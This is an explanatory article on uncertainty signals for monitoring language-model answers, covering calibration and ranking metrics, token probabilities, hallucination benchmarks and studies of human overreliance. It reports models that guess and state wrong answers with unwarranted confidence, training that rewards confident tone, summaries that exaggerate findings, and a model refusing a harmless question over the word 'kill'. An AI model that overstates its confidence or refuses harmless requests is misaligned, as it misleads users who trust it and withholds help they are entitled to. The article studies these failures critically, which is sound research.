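# Uncertainty and anomaly signals for monitoring language model outputs, and why confident wording does not show that an answer is right

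## What a monitor can observe, and how its signals are scored

Uncertainty and anomaly signals are numbers that a monitoring system attaches to the output of a large language model so that the operator can tell which answers to distrust without checking each one by hand. A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models sometimes state things that are false or that their sources do not support, which is usually called hallucination. An uncertainty signal should track the chance that an answer is wrong. An anomaly signal measures how far an input, an output or a stream of traffic is from what is normal for the system.

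Uncertainty and anomaly signals are both derived from by-products of the model's computation and use, not from the truth of its answers. What a monitor can do therefore depends on which by-products it can observe.

### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vectors, so the one at the last position comes to carry information about all the tokens before it. These intermediate vectors are the model's internal activations. A final step converts the last vector into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

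A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. The system appends the token to the text and runs the computation again for the next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, given an input $x$, is therefore a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. This is the probability of a string of characters, which is a different thing from the probability that a claim is true. "10 cents" and "$0.10" are different strings with different probabilities, though they give the same answer.

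When sampling is on, a model may give different answers to the same question. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces this variation to the wording of the input, the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the spread of the token probabilities, and the decoding rule. A deployed model's weights normally don't change, so repeating a question reveals variation from the token probabilities and the random draw. Rephrasing the question also reveals variation from the wording. Measuring variation from the weights requires several trained versions of the model, which few operators have. When models write out their reasoning before answering, two runs can reach the same answer through inconsistent reasoning.

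### Who can see what

The process leaves five things for a monitor to read.

| Observable | What it contains | Who can obtain it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The answer, including any confidence the model states | Any customer | None, or one more call to ask for a confidence |
| Further samples | More answers to the same or a rephrased question | Any customer | Several calls, plus a way to compare the answers |
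| Token probabilities | The probability of each token written, sometimes with the runners-up | Customers of some closed models; anyone with the weights | Very little |
| Internal activations | The vectors inside the network | Usually only someone with the weights | Little per answer, but most methods need labelled answers and training first |
| Traffic statistics | Answer lengths, refusal rates, topics and the like over many requests | Whoever operates the application | Logging, and a period of normal traffic for comparison |

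Researchers call methods that need only text and samples black-box, and methods that need the network's interior white-box. Token probabilities fall between the two. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 papers, calls them gray-box, whereas Ou and colleagues count them as white-box. A customer of a closed model who reads "white-box" in a paper should therefore check whether the method needs the network's interior or only token probabilities. Providers differ in what they return. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, for instance, returned no token probabilities in the tests for *Why Don't You Know?* (2026). Someone who hosts an open-weight model can read everything in the table.

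A customer who sees only text and samples may be at less of a disadvantage than one would expect. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether answers from three open models of seven to eight billion parameters were right, adding one kind of observation at a time. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a better score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the classifier that used only the meanings of the sampled answers scored 0.871 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. Adding token probabilities raised this to 0.884, and then adding activations raised it to 0.908. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the corresponding scores were 0.922, 0.929 and 0.965. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, all the gains were about 0.01 or less.

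The comparison somewhat favours a monitor without access to the model's activations, because the baseline already used 20 extra samples per question, which is expensive on live traffic. The classifiers were also trained on labelled answers. On the trivia questions, the activations helped most with errors that the model made at high probability, which are the ones an operator would most like to catch.

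### Truth, support and harm

An operator who asks for a single "quality score" usually wants to know whether an answer is true, whether the supplied documents support it, and whether it is harmful. These properties can easily vary independently. Suppose a shop's assistant is given an outdated price list. An answer that copies the list exactly is supported but false. If the model ignores the list and happens to recall the right price from its training data, the answer is true but unsupported. Accurate instructions for making a poison are true and harmful, and a chemistry text may support them fully.

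Researchers cannot directly observe how uncertain a model was, so they judge an uncertainty signal by how well it predicts something they can check. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 tested signals against whether the answer was correct, and only 11 against whether it was supported. The survey has no category for harm.

These signals are only indirectly linked even to whether an answer is true. Most of them measure how widely the model's predictions spread, and a narrow spread looks much the same whether the answer is true or false.

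A monitor can test whether documents support an answer by comparing the two texts, for example with a second model that judges whether the documents entail the answer. The first model's uncertainty is only partial evidence of support, because its token probabilities depend on its training data as well as the documents in the prompt, and a high probability may come from either. Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish support from causal reliance, which means that the model used the documents to produce the answer. Establishing reliance requires tracing contributions inside the network, for instance by measuring how much weight the model gives to the documents compared with the text it has already written. Customers of a closed model cannot do this, and most published methods are scored against labels of support rather than reliance.

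Uncertainty signals are poor indicators of harm. A model can put nearly all its probability on one dangerous answer and repeat it in every sample. The signals would then indicate high confidence, which would be justified if the instructions in the answer work. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the decision to answer or refuse as depending on a separate estimate, the probability of harm given the request. That estimate can be wrong independently, as when a model refuses a harmless question because it contains the word "kill". An operator worried about harm needs a separate detector with its own labels and threshold.

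### Missing knowledge, unclear questions and several right answers

A model may spread its probability over many answers because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more training data could in principle reduce it. The spread may also arise because the question has several readings or several right answers, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are fair replies. A monitor that treats all spread as a sign of error will flag either answer.

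Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, write the split as a formula. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over answers with different meanings and $p$ the model's distribution. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{from the question}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{from missing knowledge}}$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, $H$ the entropy (how spread out the right answers are) and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far the model's distribution lies from the true one). If someone asks which hormone a patient with type 1 diabetes lacks, the only right answer is insulin, so $H(p^*)$ is zero and the expression reduces to $-\log p(\text{insulin})$. A model that spreads its probability widely cannot have put much on insulin, so spread is a sound warning on such questions. But if someone asks which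 medication to take for type 2 diabetes, several drugs are plausible, and a wide spread may be what a well-informed model should produce.

A monitor sees only $p$. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one third to each of three answers. If all three are equally good, $p$ equals $p^*$ and the missing-knowledge term is zero. If only one is right, the term is $\log 3$, about 1.1. The monitor observes the same $p$ in both cases. Tomov and colleagues proved that, in general, no function of the output distribution alone can distinguish such cases. This is because at least one of $K$ answers has probability $1/K$ or less, and if that answer is the only right one, the missing-knowledge term is at least $\log K$.

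They also found that existing methods did little better than chance on two sets of questions with several answers. They tested the methods against the model's distance from $p^*$, which they estimated by counting how often facts occur together in text. For "one essential component of the fire triangle", the target was 35% heat, 36% fuel and 29% oxygen. A model that always replies "heat" is very far from that target, even though it is never wrong. So the experiment shows that the methods fail to measure what a model knows about the range of answers, which is harder than catching wrong ones.

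Researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and their colleagues ran a test closer to a monitor's job in *Why Don't You Know?*. They wrote 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one that accepted any of several, and one that lacked the context needed to answer, where the only correct response was to ask for clarification. They ran 16 uncertainty methods on five models and scored how well each method ranked answers so that bad ones would be discarded first, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers differ in meaning, averaged 0.589 on the single-answer questions, 0.429 where several answers were right, and 0.444 on a mixture of single-answer and unanswerable questions. Scores for the models' own stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262 and 0.422, respectively.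 Every method scored lower on average, although on two of the models some methods did slightly better with several valid answers than with one.

Having several valid answers raises uncertainty scores, while missing context can lower them. If $N$ answers are equally valid and the model knows them all, each gets probability $1/N$, so a score based on the negative logarithm of that probability is $\log N$ even for a correct answer, which causes false alarms. When context was missing, the models almost never asked what the user meant. They settled on one reading and kept to it, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they simply got wrong, and the monitor misses the problem. Unclear questions do not always lower uncertainty (the dyslexia question could easily produce a spread of answers), so a fixed correction is hard to find.

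One remedy is to estimate separately how ambiguous each question is. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues gave their error predictor such an estimate, its ranking improved, for some signals by more than ten points on the same kind of scale multiplied by 100. But ambiguity is hard to detect from outside the model. On AmbigQA, a question set with many ambiguous items, each of their six uncertainty scores separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B. Using the model's activations gave 0.71 to 0.73. Access to the weights therefore helps somewhat more with detecting ambiguity than it did with detecting plain errors.

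The two sources are also less distinct than the formula suggests. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention because the same variability can be assigned to either source, depending on the model and the information it receives. The question about type 2 diabetes, for example, may have one best answer if the prompt includes the patient's record. Supplying context, or letting the system ask for it, can remove uncertainty that no signal could have explained.

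### Scoring a signal

A signal can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and ranking ability. It is well calibrated if its confidence scores match the share of answers that are correct, so that 80% of all answers scored 0.8 are right. Ranking ability is how reliably the signal scores wrong answers lower than right ones, whatever its scale.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. Take every pair made of one right and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher score, with a tie as half:

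$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|} \sum_{i \in R} \sum_{j \in W} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

$R$ and $W$ are the sets of right and wrong answers, and $s_i$ is the signal for answer $i$. The score depends only on the order of the signals, so any numerical signal works, including entropy, as long as one flips the sign of any signal that tends to be higher for wrong answers.

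Expected calibration error (ECE) needs confidences between 0 and 1. It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b) \right|$$

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

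$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both.

Suppose nine of ten answers are right. Signal A scores every answer 0.9, while Signal B scores the nine right answers 0.99 and the wrong one 0.95.

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all ten answers in one bin | 0 | 0.086 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.090 |

A is perfectly calibrated, because its mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.9. But it cannot help find the error, because all nine pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, and any threshold accepts either every answer or none. B's mean confidence of 0.986 overstates the accuracy by 0.086, but a cut-off at 0.97 rejects only the wrong answer.

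Signals A and B have the same Brier score to three decimals, 0.090 (B's is 0.0903). The single wrong answer accounts for most of the total squared error, 0.81 out of 0.90 for A and 0.9025 out of 0.9034 for B. The ECE depends on the bins. Putting B's two values in separate bins raises its ECE from 0.086 to 0.104, even though the signal is unchanged.

With enough labelled answers, an operator can repair B by relabelling its scale so that each value matches the observed accuracy. The AUROC stays at 1 as long as the order stays the same. Ten answers with one error are far too few to do this in practice. Relabelling can't repair A, because A gives all ten answers the same number.

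Published work relies heavily on ranking measures. Of the 146 papers on correctness in the survey by Liang and colleagues, 81 report no other kind. Some published AUROC figures are flawed. A sound, high AUROC is a reason to try a signal for sorting answers, but it doesn't show that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right.

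## Why confident wording is weak evidence of a correct answer

The wording of an answer is the easiest signal to observe, and readers already use it. Someone who replies "it was 1912" usually has better grounds than someone who replies "1912, I think", so most people have learned to trust the first reply more. The same habit would work with a language model if the model hedged or declined mainly on the questions it was going to get wrong.

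### How often models answer when they should decline

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark for roughly this. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software and other fields, each with one short answer that only an expert is likely to know. Models work from memory, without documents or a search tool. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that declining is better than being wrong. A separate grading model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies in those four groups, the two main scores are

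$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so a model that declines every question gets 0. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the current leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so the model answered about 12 of every 100 questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 57% of the time (12/21), even though it was prompted to hold back. Rounding in the published figures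 means this hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The lowest listed rates are 4% for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, and 8% for the far smaller LFM3-1.7B.

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean a model's answers are reliable. A reader sees only the answers a model gives and needs to know what share of them are wrong. The published scores are enough to calculate this share, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right and wrong answers combined, excluding partial answers.

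| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, per 100 questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 13% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had less than a third of GPT-5's hallucination rate because it declined to answer far more often. But it also answered far fewer questions correctly, and the answers it gave were wrong about as often as GPT-5's. Fable 5.2 is much better on all three measures. The table probably understates that improvement, since Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy before testing the 2026 models.

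Jackson and colleagues filtered the questions for difficulty, so these percentages don't estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use. They are relevant to confident wording because the prompt told the models to answer only if confident, which made any answer in effect a claim of confidence. In 2025, about half of the answers given by the models in the table were wrong, and the best model of late 2026 still gets about one in eight wrong.

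Chatbots seem to decline questions even less often when nobody invites them to. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of five chatbots on health topics such as vaccines, stem cells and nutrition. Half the answers were problematic to some degree, yet the chatbots refused only two of 250 questions and wrote with consistent certainty and few caveats. Because their tone hardly varied, it can't be used to rank the answers. Some of the questions were deliberately adversarial, which raises the share of bad answers but doesn't explain why they sounded like the good ones.

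Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) covers questions closer to everyday use. The British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The results were mixed, but many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Chatbots did worse in an earlier trial, mentioned in Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, where they made dozens of major errors in assessing false claims, though the two exercises used different questions.

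The remaining errors included outdated figures and policies presented as current, and rules for one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied in all four nations. Such a statement may have been true a year earlier, or may be true in England, and the mistake is stating it without that qualification. By repeating questions daily, Full Fact also found that chatbots sometimes gave inconsistent answers to the same question, which a reader or tester who asks only once would miss. The report used only 22 questions, too few to estimate an overall error rate.

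### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace models' tendency to answer without the relevant information to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern and appear in the training text once or never. The model can't infer the birthday, but it can easily produce a plausible date. In the second stage, further training could teach the model to decline in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because developers judge models by benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

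Suppose the model's best guess has a probability $q$ of being right, and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. The expected score for answering is

$$q - k(1 - q)$$

and declining scores 0. When $k$ is 0, as on most benchmarks, answering earns $q$, which is never worse than declining. On 100 questions where the model has a 20% chance each time, it expects 20 points from guessing and none from honesty. With a penalty of 1, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, the same guesses would cost it 60 points. In general, answering pays only when

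$$q > \frac{k}{1 + k}$$

which is one half for a penalty of 1, three quarters for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state such a threshold in the question, so that a model can know how sure it has to be.

The calculation is sound, but the argument holds only if developers also train or select models on these scores. A benchmark run after training can't change the model. This link is plausible because developers compete on published accuracy and choose between candidate versions partly by such numbers, but it is unclear how much of the guessing it explains. The Gemini 4 models' rates of 4% show that a current model can avoid guessing almost completely. This is evidence against the claim that guessing is unavoidable, but it is consistent with the view that a model learns whatever its developer rewards.

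A second difficulty is that a model can have a high hallucination rate even if it judges its own chances of being right well. Under a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the break-even point is 50%, so a model that is 60% sure should answer, even though it will be wrong four times in ten. Fable 5.2's answers were right about 87% of the time, far above break-even. Its 57% hallucination rate is therefore compatible with judging its chances well and answering whenever the odds are favourable. An operator for whom one wrong answer undoes the benefit of nine right ones needs a threshold of 90%, and a model tuned to the net score would answer too often.

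The argument also does not explain tone. The incentive explains why a model offers a date at all, but not why it leaves out "probably", since a right-or-wrong grader gives "1912" and "probably 1912" the same mark.

### Why the guess sounds sure

Human preferences are a more likely source of the confident tone. After a model has learned to predict text, many developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model so that its replies get higher rewards. Any feature of a reply that raises the reward becomes more common, whether or not it is related to correctness.

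Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour replies that express confidence. They attached high or low confidence scores to replies and found that reward models tended to favour the high scores regardless of the quality of the reply. A language model trained with such a reward model learns to express more confidence, because doing so is rewarded even when the answer is poor.

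The confidence in this experiment was a number attached to the reply, and a preference for "confidence: 9" need not extend to a preference for "it was 1912" over "I think it was 1912". *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that it does. The paper reports a bias against text that expresses uncertainty in the human comparisons that developers use to train reward models. The people who made the comparisons may not have been mistaken. An unhedged answer is easier to use, and preferring it was reasonable if unhedged answers in the collection were also right more often. But training then rewards the unhedged style itself, which is only loosely associated with being right, and the style spreads to answers that don't warrant it.

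Changes to training can remove at least part of the bias. Leng and colleagues changed how the reward model learns and how training uses its scores, and the resulting models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better, without a loss in general ability. Their experiments used small open models, and developers of frontier models now also train on tasks whose answers a program can check, so that human preferences don't affect the reward. The 2024 results therefore don't show whether a particular commercial model has the bias or how strong it is.

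Other experiments show more directly that training can make a model's tone warmer and its answers less accurate. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute trained language models to write with more warmth and empathy, then compared them with the originals on tasks such as medical advice and questions about conspiracy theories. The warmer models were less accurate, and follow-up tests indicated that the warmth caused the drop, rather than some other effect of the extra training. Warmth is different from confidence, but a reader who took a reassuring tone as a sign of care would have trusted the less accurate models.

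Summaries show more clearly what tone a model adds, because they can be compared with the original text. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes an analysis of 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models. Six of the models systematically exaggerated the original claims, often through small changes such as turning "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective". Asking the models for more accuracy made them exaggerate more often. In these cases the model removed caution that was in the original text, so the summary's certainty was no evidence about the finding. The analysis doesn't identify which stage of training is responsible.

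### What people do with a wrong answer

Poor evidence does harm mainly when readers trust it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total to see how access to an AI answer affects people who are free to decline to answer. Everyone received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. In the AI conditions, participants could see answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions, and the model answered nearly all the questions incorrectly.

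| Study | Participants | How the AI answer reached them | Questions declined without AI | Questions declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | Stored answer, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | Stored answer, on request | 17% (21% with money at stake) | 1% (2%) |
| 3 | 843 | Stored answer, on request | 32% (41%) | 2% (8%) |
| 4 | 853 | Stored answer, shown automatically | 35% (39%) | 1% (7%) |

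In Study 2 the researchers also asked participants how confident they were in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, mean confidence was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. The share of questions answered correctly was 28% without AI and 10% with it. Since the AI group gave fewer right answers, the advice must have led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right.

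In the conditions with money at stake, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under these rules, which the AA-Omniscience net score also uses, one should answer only when more likely right than wrong. Money helped a little. Participants asked for advice less often in Studies 2 and 3, where they had a choice, and those with AI got a larger share of answers right in all three experiments. But in Study 4, participants with AI still declined only 7% of questions and got 14% right, which implies an average loss of about 6.5 cents per question. Those without AI lost less than one cent per question on average.

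The design limits what these results show in two ways. First, the advice was almost always wrong, and participants got no feedback that would have revealed this. Relying on a system that is usually right is sensible, and Marcoccia and colleagues say they haven't tested whether people decline as rarely in that case. Newer models they checked, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest question right. Second, every AI answer came in the model's ordinary style. Nobody saw a hedged version, so the results show how readily people accept a fluent wrong answer, but not how much the confident wording contributed.

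Real systems tend to give good answers. The Open Data Institute tested models on questions about British public services and found them generally accurate, but with a long tail of significantly wrong answers. Users therefore have good reason to trust the next answer and get little practice in spotting errors. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports the institute's warning that people tend to follow incorrect automated advice because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

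### Experiments that vary the manner

Researchers can isolate the effect of confident wording by keeping a chatbot's content fixed and changing only how it is expressed. In a study at Aalborg University, 24 participants rated confident answers as more credible than uncertain ones and more often chose the confident chatbot as their main source. But some participants lost trust when the chatbot seemed too sure of itself without giving support, and some found "I'm not sure" honest. With so few participants, the study is better evidence that these different reactions exist than of how common each is.

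A larger experiment, by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, varied how conversational the chatbot was. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that 477 participants asked a health question to what they believed was a new assistant. It always replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants who got the more conversational replies found them more credible. Because every reply was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling truth from falsehood or more trusting of all replies.

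In the same experiment, a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect had no effect on trust. Trust fell only among participants who clicked a button to check the claim. When clicking was optional, nearly half did, and they may already have been more doubtful. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, likewise found that the choice to check depends largely on the user, since some people always check and others never do. In their study, a warmer chatbot led people to agree more often with its incorrect answers, and people kept relying on the chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. A disclaimer under every answer is therefore a poor substitute for a system that identifies which answers need checking.

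Warnings sometimes work. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people genuine answers and answers with smaller or larger hallucinations. A warning lowered the perceived accuracy of the hallucinated answers but left that of the genuine ones much the same. Lowering trust in everything would have made readers more cautious but no more accurate. A polite manner can also help. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave participants a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot and found that politeness made them less susceptible to its hallucinations. Politeness, warmth, chattiness and confidence may well have different effects, so these experiments shouldn't be treated as repeated measurements of one thing.

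In *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, researchers at Radboud University compared fluent with curt language and correct with hallucinated content. Users rated an eloquent system that shared incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. They may have missed the errors, or they may have cared about correctness but marked the system up for its eloquence by as much as they marked it down for its errors. Either way, operators who use user ratings to measure quality should be worried, because higher ratings could come from better answers or merely from smoother ones.

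Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence further, even when the answers were no more accurate. Brevity isn't a sign of quality either, since the Open Data Institute's models wrote less and became less accurate when given examples to follow.

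Most of this evidence comes from readers of English. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans Overrely on Overconfident Language Models, Across Languages*, found that models often attached markers of certainty to wrong answers in all five languages they studied. The models did follow some known differences between languages, producing the most markers of uncertainty in Japanese and the most markers of certainty in German and Mandarin. Readers adjusted too. They were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedges in Japanese are often only polite. A rule that flags every answer containing "I think" would therefore need a separate test, and probably a separate list of phrases, for each language a system uses.

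### What a hedge is worth

Hedges may still carry information. If a model writes "very likely" when its answer has good but incomplete support, and "possibly" when its answer is a guess, then a monitor could read the words. A further experiment by Steyvers and colleagues gives some support for this. They rewrote the explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence, taken from its token probabilities. Readers' estimates then became more accurate, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People can therefore use hedges when the hedges are sound, but the experiment needed token probabilities to place them correctly, and an operator who has those probabilities can use them directly.

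The words would also need a stable meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" in its reports as a probability of at least 90%, but language models are not bound by such a convention. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested how models interpret statements in which a person expresses some degree of uncertainty. The models were asked what probability that person had in mind, and seven of the ten gave numbers close to those that people give. However, the models' numbers depended much more than people's did on whether the statement was true, because the models' own knowledge of the subject affected how they interpreted someone else's words.

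A model can understand a phrase without using it accurately. For example, it may interpret "very likely" as 90% but use it in answers that are right 60% of the time. The only way to learn how often a model is right when it uses the phrase is to collect the answers that contain it and count the correct ones. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is a separate method, and the number may not match the wording of the answer.

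When Zhou and colleagues prompted models to express their confidence in words, an average of 47% of the answers that the models marked as confident were wrong. Those models dated from 2023 and early 2024, and the AA-Omniscience figures suggest that the best models now err much less often when they commit to an answer. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the decisiveness of newer models' wording matched how consistently they gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. The models largely failed, and simply prompting them to express their uncertainty brought only small gains. The wording is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's answers vary. This result doesn't settle whether hedged answers are wrong more often, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

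For the models of late 2026, it is safest to treat whether confident wording indicates a correct answer as an open question for each model and each use, because the answer probably differs between systems. Some hedges depend more on the subject than on the chance of error. For example, a chatbot may add a line about consulting a doctor to every medical answer, including those that any textbook would confirm. Whoever writes the instructions for a deployed assistant can also ask for a plain, decisive style, which would remove most of the hedges without adding any knowledge.

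An example shows how much an operator could learn from moderately informative hedging. Suppose that a model gets 100 of every 1,000 answers wrong, and that it hedges on 20% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 45 | 20 | 31% |
| Plain answers | 855 | 80 | 8.6% |

In this invented example, the model is four times as likely to hedge when it is wrong, which is fairly favorable to hedging as a signal. A hedged answer has a 31% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for all answers, so hedges are well worth flagging. But an answer without a hedge still has an 8.6% chance of being wrong. Four fifths of the wrong answers contain no hedge, and hedging has an AUROC of about 0.58 for ranking answers.

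The imbalance arises because models rarely hedge. If nearly all answers are plainly worded, the error rate among them must be close to the overall error rate. For plain wording to halve the chance of error in this example, the model would have to hedge on 55% of its wrong answers and only 5% of its right ones. A monitor can reasonably queue a hedged answer for checking, but it shouldn't exempt an answer because it is worded confidently.

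## Reading the model's token probabilities

A model that writes "it was 1912" may have given the year a probability of 0.98 or 0.30, and the sentence reads the same either way. A monitor that receives the token probabilities can distinguish these cases. Using the probabilities takes four steps.

1. Request log probabilities along with the answer. The provider's interface then returns the natural logarithm of each token's probability, and often the figures for a few runners-up. A log probability of −0.02 means a probability of 0.98, and −1.20 means 0.30.
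2. Find the tokens that carry the answer. If the question was when a bridge opened and the reply is "The old stone bridge over the river opened in 1912", only the year matters. Some models split a year into pieces such as "19" and "12", and the monitor then has to multiply the probabilities of the pieces.
3. Combine the probabilities into one number.
4. Compare that number with a threshold chosen on labelled answers, and flag the answer if it falls on the wrong side.

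The second step is easy when the answer is a label or a field in a form. In free text, software has to search for dates, names and amounts, or a second model has to mark them.

### One doubtful date among ten tokens

Suppose each of the ten words in the reply about the bridge is one token, and that the first nine have a probability of 0.98 each and the date has 0.30. Let $T$ be the number of tokens, $p_t$ the probability of the token that appears at position $t$, and $p_t(v)$ the probability of any token $v$ in the vocabulary at that position.

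| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | 0.25 |
| Length-normalised probability (the geometric mean) | $\left(\prod_t p_t\right)^{1/T}$ | 0.87 |
| Perplexity | $\left(\prod_t p_t\right)^{-1/T}$ | 1.15 |
| Minimum token probability | $\min_t p_t$ | 0.30 |
| Token entropy, at one position | $-\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$ | Depends on the runners-up |
| Margin, at one position | Highest $p_t(v)$ minus the second highest | Depends on the runners-up |

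The geometric mean is high, at 0.87, because nine easy words offset the date's low probability. In a longer answer, the date would barely lower the mean. With 49 tokens at 0.98 and the same date at 0.30, the mean is 0.96. Perplexity has the same problem because it is the reciprocal of the geometric mean.

The sequence probability falls to 0.25, but it would be about the same for ten tokens at 0.87 each, or for 69 tokens at 0.98 each. It therefore can't distinguish one very uncertain token from many slightly uncertain ones, or from a long answer. The minimum token probability identifies the date however long the answer is, but it is also the easiest measure to trigger by accident, because one unusual word anywhere in the answer is enough.

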